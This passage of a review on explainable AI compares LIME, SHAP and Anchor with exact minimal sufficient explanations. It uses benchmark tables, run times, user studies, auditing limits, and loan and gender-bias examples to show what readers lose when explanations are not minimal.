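They also took the sufficient explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor and used the exact method to remove unnecessary features. A "vast majority" of these explanations were not minimal. Many had a large number of unnecessary features, and the number grew when background knowledge was taken into account. Defending the three methods by narrowing the range of inputs therefore weakens the case that their explanations are minimal. SHAP's explanations were sufficient for over 90% of predictions under the more lenient test, but most of them contained features that the prediction didn't need.

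One argument for keeping the strict test is that training data may represent real inputs poorly, and that the inputs may change after deployment, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out. In the earlier case where 95% of guarantors are solvent, the loan rule "guarantor named" has a precision of 96%. If a recession reduces the share of solvent guarantors to 60%, the precision falls to 70%, even though the model is the same. The explanation "stable income and low debt" still guarantees approval. Whether this justifies the longer explanations depends on how far the inputs are likely to move. In a recession, a bank has more reason to worry about new combinations of realistic values than about impossible ones, such as an unmarried husband.

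### Images with barely visible changes

Impossible inputs are hardly a problem in the image tests by Bassan and colleagues, because the free pixels can change only slightly and every counterexample looks like the original picture. In 2025 they tested Anchor and SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets) on 100 images per dataset. Like Anchor, SIS is a heuristic that looks for a small set of features that is nearly enough for the prediction.

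| Images | Anchor sufficient | SIS sufficient | Exact method sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 22% | 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 6% | 100% |

The counterexamples behind these failures are closer to the instance than most of the copies that Anchor itself draws, so distance is not a reason to dismiss them. But Anchor makes its copies by covering patches with parts of other pictures, while a solver searches for the worst combination of tiny changes across all the free pixels. Such combinations resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model, and random sampling would almost never produce them.

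Anchor's 3% on the photographs is probably due as much to a fragile network as to poor explanations. Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, but only 0.001 for photographs, because that network was "not very robust". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ordinary image file cannot store changes that small, because its neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart.

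The size of an exact explanation also depends on how much change the user allows. For handwritten digits, the average explanation had 59 pixels with a limit of 0.007, 153 with 0.010 and 219 with 0.012. A pixel that is redundant under one limit can be necessary under a slightly larger one. Similarly, background knowledge can make a feature in a table redundant.

Bassan and colleagues made one comparison that does not depend on sufficiency, using traffic-sign pictures in which the sign's location is marked. On average, 93% of the pixels in their exact explanations were inside the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchor. This suggests that the exact explanations were better focused on the sign, but if a network also relies on the background, a faithful explanation has to include it.

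### Linear models that can abstain

Fernandes and Rocha compared Anchor with exact explanations on ten datasets in March 2026, using logistic regression models that can decline to decide. They treated "declined" as a third class so that Anchor could explain it. They measured the size of the explanations and how quickly they were computed, but not whether Anchor's rules were sufficient.

In many cases, a rule's size alone shows that it isn't sufficient, because it has fewer conditions than the smallest sufficient set. The table gives the average number of conditions on five of the datasets.

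| Dataset | Features | Decided: smallest set | Decided: Anchor | Declined: smallest set | Declined: Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Credit Card | 29 | 15.8 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| Spambase (spam emails) | 57 | 28.2 | 1.2 | 44.0 | 2.2 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 784 | 253.2 | 0.2 | 533.0 | 0.0 |

On the spam data, Anchor's rules had about one condition on average, while a guarantee requires about 28, so nearly all of the rules must have been too short. The breast cancer data are the exception. Anchor's rules there had more conditions on average than the smallest sufficient sets, so at least some were longer than a guarantee required.

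On the credit card data, Anchor's rules for decided cases had an average of 0.19 conditions, so at least 81% of them had none. Fernandes and Rocha explain that if a model gives almost every input the same class, the empty rule reaches 95% precision. This rule satisfies Anchor's definition, but a customer learns nothing from it about their own case.

The empty rules for handwritten digits are harder to justify. The model declined to classify three of the 41 test images, and Anchor returned an empty rule for each. An empty rule would be right only if the model declined to classify almost every input. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that with so many features, Anchor's sampling does not find the complex rule it needs, so Anchor returns a trivial one.

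The objection about impossible inputs applies strongly to this comparison. Fernandes and Rocha let every feature take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. For the digits, this includes images of pure noise, and an explanation needs 253 pixels partly to rule those out. They didn't repeat the comparison with background knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain for realistic inputs. Given what Yu and colleagues found, the gap would probably shrink considerably but not disappear.

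### Run times

The four comparisons suggest that exact explanations take too long to compute for larger neural networks, but not for most of the other models. Long computing time is a common reason for accepting a heuristic instead. The table gives the average time per explanation in seconds. The studies used different computers and datasets, so only times in the same row are comparable.

| Study and model | Exact | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
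|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, boosted trees | 0.12–8.3 | 0.28–0.64 | – | 0.10–0.39 |
| Yu and colleagues, decision lists | 0.002 | 3.8 | 42.6 | 3.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, boosted trees | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| Yu and colleagues, binarized neural networks | 0.20 | 15.6 | 183 | 11.4 |
| Bassan and colleagues, digits | 122 | – | – | 0.56 |
| Bassan and colleagues, photographs | 1,181 | – | – | 1.2 |
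| Bassan and colleagues, traffic signs | 10,235 | – | – | 0.14 |
| Fernandes and Rocha, linear models, decided cases | 0.001–0.023 | – | – | 0.14–258 |

(In the first row, the exact time is for repairing an explanation that failed the check. It exceeds half a second only on the German credit data.)

For the neural networks of Bassan and colleagues, Anchor ran about 200 to 73,000 times as fast as the exact method. SIS was slow. It took 323 seconds per digit, longer than the exact method, and 554 and 95 seconds per image on the other two datasets.

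For linear models, the exact method is faster than Anchor, because it only sorts the features by how much each can change the score, while Anchor has to run the model thousands of times. Decision lists and small binarized networks also translate into formulas that a solver handles quickly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, background knowledge cut the average time per exact explanation from 2 to 1 milliseconds for decision lists and from 196 to 152 for binarized networks, but made almost no difference for boosted trees (80 against 82). Extracting the rules took under 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets and up to 50 minutes for the other three, but a bank would have to do this only once per dataset.

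SHAP was the fastest method on boosted trees, probably because of Tree SHAP, and the slowest on the other two kinds of model. The exact methods in the table all need access to the model's structure, so these times don't help someone who can only query the model.

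## What a reader loses when an explanation is not minimal

An explanation with missing or redundant conditions can mislead anyone who acts on it. For the approved loan applicant with a stable income, low debt and a named but insolvent guarantor, the only explanation that is both sufficient and minimal is {stable income, low debt}.

### One condition too many

Adding "guarantor named" to the rule "if income is stable and debt is low, then approve" cuts its coverage from 25% of applicants to 12.5%. Someone with a stable income, low debt and no guarantor could have learned from the shorter rule that the bank would approve them, but the longer rule does not cover their case.

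The extra condition also suggests that the applicant needed a guarantor, so they might ask a relative to sign again for the next loan, although it would make no difference. People usually expect an explanation to contain only what matters. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) connect this expectation with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

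In a story about decision trees, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a bank manager who adopts a supposedly interpretable model and then hears applicants complain that its long explanations are obscure. In experiments they cite, often more than 80% of a tree's paths gave redundant explanations.

### One condition too few

Suppose the bank instead explains the approval with "guarantor named". This rule is wrong about 15% of the people it covers. Those people all have insolvent guarantors, and so does our applicant. If the applicant believes that the guarantor secured the loan and takes on more debt, the bank will refuse their next application.

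An unreliable explanation also makes it harder to find faults in the model. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, points out that if an exact explanation conflicts with background knowledge, so does the model. If a heuristic explanation conflicts with it, the explanation may be wrong instead. A loan officer who reads the explanation "guarantor named" can't tell whether the model ignores solvency or the explanation left it out.

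### Gender in a bias audit

Take a second bank, which approves an application if

stable income AND (low debt OR male)

so that high debt counts only against women. Half of the applicants are men, half have a stable income and 92% have low debt, all independently. The table lists the minimal sufficient sets for three applicants whom this bank approves.

| Applicant | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
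| Man, stable income, high debt | {stable income, male} |
| Woman, stable income, low debt | {stable income, low debt} |
| Man, stable income, low debt | {stable income, low debt} and {stable income, male} |

For the man with high debt, the rule "if income is stable, then approve" has a precision of 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96. That is above Anchor's usual threshold, and no rule with more conditions covers as many people, so an ideal search would return it. An auditor would see no mention of gender, although the bank would have refused a woman with the same income and debt.

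The woman's approval did not depend on her gender. If a method adds the redundant condition "female" to her explanation, an auditor could conclude that the bank favours women, which is the opposite of the truth.

Even a minimal explanation can leave out the role of gender for the man with low debt. The bank can show him {stable income, low debt}, which is sufficient and minimal, and never mention that being male would have made up for high debt. An auditor therefore needs to know whether gender appears in any minimal explanation, not just in the one the bank shows. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise this question about a refused loan. For decision trees, an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time. For classifiers written as a list of alternative routes, like the original loan formula, the question is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so in general it is as hard as finding a smallest explanation for a neural network.

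### When methods disagree

LIME, SHAP and Anchor can give different explanations even for the original loan applicant, and even with unlimited samples. LIME at its default width ranks the named guarantor first. SHAP ranks income and debt first, and Anchor's beam search returns only those two.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn that model-agnostic methods may give unrelated explanations for the same instance. They don't say how often, but the 2019 results of Ignatiev and colleagues imply a minimum for how often LIME's and Anchor's explanations differ. If one method's set of features is sufficient and the other's is not, the two sets must differ. On the income data, LIME's sets were sufficient for 38.7% of the rows and Anchor's for 19.5%, so the methods chose different sets for at least 19.2% of the rows. By the same reasoning, they differed for at least 21% of the rows in the lending data, 14%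 in the German credit data, 12% in Compas and 5% in the re-arrest data.

The true rates are probably much higher, because two insufficient sets can also differ. Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *ProfileXAI*, found that the three methods' explanations of a neural network's heart disease predictions also differed in length. Anchor's explanations involved 3.5 of the 13 features on average, LIME's 4.2 and SHAP's 8.6.

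Two methods can explain the same prediction differently and both be correct. For the loan applicant whose guarantor is solvent, one might return {stable income, low debt} and the other {guarantor named, guarantor solvent}. But without a guarantee, a reader can't tell whether both explanations are correct or at least one is wrong. A bank could also pick whichever explanation suits it.

### Checking explanations from outside

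An applicant who distrusts the bank might compare their decision and explanation with those of other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how much such a group could find out. The auditor in their study receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's prediction and the explanation, but can't inspect the model or choose new inputs.

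In this audit, each explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple classifier that should match the model there. For Anchor, the region contains every input that satisfies the rule, and the simple classifier always gives the same answer. An explanation is bad if the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the inputs in its region. The auditor estimates what share of the explanations are bad.

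To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The number of cases needed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the smallest region's share of the population. If the auditor has too few, then for any auditing procedure, some model and set of explanations will make the estimate wrong with probability at least one third.

Redundant conditions make the regions smaller. To find 100 applicants who satisfy "stable income and low debt", an auditor needs a sample of about 400. If the rule also includes the named guarantor, the sample must be about 800, and if it fixes all four of the applicant's values, about 4,000. Twenty more redundant yes-or-no conditions on top of income and debt, each true of half the applicants, would raise the number to about 420 million. (The formal result assumes at least one continuous feature, which the loan data lack, but small regions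 cause the same difficulty here.)

Some explanations cover only a small region even when they have no redundant conditions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. A linear explanation that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of the data in that ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one data point in a billion.

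Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders can audit Anchor's rules on tables with few features, but not explanations of images or other high-dimensional data. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because its scores don't come with a region in which they should hold. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model's behaviour, so a company could still choose accurate explanations that mislead in some other way. The researchers see no solution except giving the auditor more access to the model.

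### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested what people learn from explanations by asking 26 students, who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, to predict a model's output for new inputs. For the income and re-arrest data, each student first looked at ten predictions without explanations, and then saw one and later two explanations from either LIME or Anchor. After each stage, they made predictions for ten new cases. The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two images, after seeing explanations of its other answers.

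The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in the table is the percentage of answers that were correct, and perceived coverage is the percentage of cases that students chose to answer.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchor | Perceived coverage, LIME | Perceived coverage, Anchor | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, Anchor |
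|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income | Two | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | One | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | Two | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First image | One round | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second image | One round | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

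Students were faster with Anchor in every comparison and more precise in four of the six. They were slightly more precise with LIME in the other two. On the first image, students were less precise with LIME than without any explanation (57.5% against 61.5%). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchor.

However, the students with Anchor answered far fewer cases. After seeing one explanation on the income data, students with LIME got about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while students with Anchor got 43% right and none wrong. These are estimates, found by multiplying the average share of cases answered by the average share of those answers that were right or wrong. Anchor is better for someone who must avoid mistakes, but not necessarily for someone who has to decide every case.

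The study compares rules with scores, but the researchers did not check whether either kind of explanation was sufficient or minimal. Students could also abstain, so an unnecessary condition in a rule would not lower their precision. It would make the rule apply to fewer cases, and students would answer "I don't know" more often.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 undergraduates on income data and film reviews, using LIME, Anchor and three other kinds of explanation. The students had to answer every case, partly so that very narrow explanations would not have an advantage. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was right about half of them, because otherwise students could have done well by guessing the true answer instead of learning how the model behaves.

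In one test, students studied 16 predictions, predicted the model's output for new cases, and then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations before answering again. In the other, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

In Hase and Bansal's tests on income data, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. Anchor raised it by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6, so its true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of more than 13 points. On film reviews, neither method had a clear effect. Bassan and colleagues cite the earlier Anchor study, among others, as evidence that explanations in the form of conditions help people predict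 a model better than scores do. Hase and Bansal's results don't support that claim for Anchor, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

One example in the study is a review that calls a film "bittersweet". The model predicted that the review was positive, and Anchor's rule consisted of that one word. When the review was edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary" and change two other words, the model predicted "negative". Anchor's rule doesn't apply to a review without the word "bittersweet", so it gave students no basis for predicting the model's output on the edited version. None of the five kinds of explanation improved accuracy on this item. A proof that the rule was sufficient and minimal would not have helped either, because a sufficient condition doesn't determine what the model predicts when that condition isn't met.

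### Studies that vary the length

*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) compares short and long explanations of the same decision. Its 130 participants read about a program that scheduled two meetings for four people, then saw two explanations of why it had not chosen another schedule. An explanation's length was the number of preferences it mentioned. The shorter explanation was easier to understand for 64% of the 64 participants who compared two preferences with three, and for 81% of the 63 who compared two with four.

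These are opinions, and the study didn't test what participants understood. Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate explanations, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. Corrales and colleagues report the highest satisfaction scores for SHAP, but these scores are weaker evidence still, because a language model played the part of the users.

Saribatur and colleagues came closest to testing minimality itself. Their participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two examples of each with explanations, then classified six new specimens of each without them. One group saw the full explanations. For a second group, the researchers removed details that made no difference to the classification. For a third, they merged details that had the same effect, such as replacing "water" and "mud" with "water or mud". A fourth group saw explanations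 with both changes.

Removing irrelevant details significantly reduced the time people took to answer, and merging details significantly improved their accuracy. This suggests that redundant conditions mainly make an explanation take more effort to use, at least when each specimen has six attributes. The explanations came from small, explicit sets of rules, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with redundancy in an Anchor rule or a list of SHAP scores.

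In this experiment, a condition is "irrelevant" if it isn't needed to classify the specimens in the study. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, for example, the explanation can leave that condition out. Someone who later saw a flower with smooth leaves could then classify it wrongly, because the explanation lacks a condition needed for the wider range of flowers.

### The case against minimality

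People may not want the shortest explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. In one of the paper's examples, Bob's milk is gone and he wants to confront anyone who drank it. Either of his two roommates could have finished it alone. If both drank it, naming one is enough to explain why the milk is gone, but Bob also needs to know about the other. The paper still accepts that shorter explanations are often better, and proposes a way to measure how much of an explanation is redundant.

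The loan applicant with a solvent guarantor is in a similar position to Bob. If the bank reports only {stable income, low debt}, the applicant may fear that losing their job would mean losing the loan, even though the guarantor would still secure it. The explanation is sufficient and minimal, but it omits the second route to approval.

Exact explanations can also be too long to read. For the spam classifier in the previous section, even the smallest had 28 conditions on average. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on how many concepts an explanation of an image should contain. The researchers recommended at most 32, the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and participants were most accurate with eight or fewer. The limits may differ for tabular data, but readers are unlikely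 to keep 28 conditions in mind. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, who favour exact methods, list excessive length among the open problems.

### Listing, selecting and allowing exceptions

One reply is to list several minimal explanations, or all of them. A complete list also shows what would change the decision, because any change that leads to refusal must break every minimal set. For the applicant with a solvent guarantor, that means losing either the stable income or the low debt, and also either the guarantor or the guarantor's solvency. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that, in general, the smallest groups of features that could change a prediction are the minimal groups that include at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. For some models, such as naive Bayes classifiers, an algorithm can produce the list one set at a time with only a short wait between sets. But the list can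 be long, as in the earlier example where one House member had 30 minimal sets.

Another reply is to choose one explanation by a stated criterion. Fernandes and Rocha choose the smallest. Iser draws further criteria from the social sciences, including generality, which favours the conditions that explain the most cases, and anomaly, which favours those that explain the fewest. The applicant with a solvent guarantor has two minimal sets of two features each, so size can't decide between them. Under generality, the choice is the guarantor and the guarantor's solvency, which cover 40% of applicants. Under anomaly, it is income and debt, which cover 25%.

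A criterion that suits most readers, such as generality, may be wrong for an audit. At the bank that holds high debt only against women, a man with a stable income and low debt has two minimal sets. One includes "male" and covers 25% of applicants, and the other includes low debt instead and covers 46%. Choosing the more general set would therefore always hide the bias in his case.

A third reply is to accept some exceptions. Bassan and colleagues report that researchers have moved towards probabilistic explanations because strict ones are often too large or uninformative. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, allowing exceptions made explanations of random forests much shorter. For someone who wants a general idea of why the model made a prediction, a rule with three conditions and a known error rate is probably more useful than an exact rule with twelve.

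The error rate is an average, however, and the errors may be concentrated in one group. At the biased bank, "if income is stable, then approve" is wrong for only 4% of the people it covers, but that 4% consists of every woman it covers who has high debt. An auditor would need error rates broken down by both sex and debt to see this, because the rate for women as a whole is only 8%.
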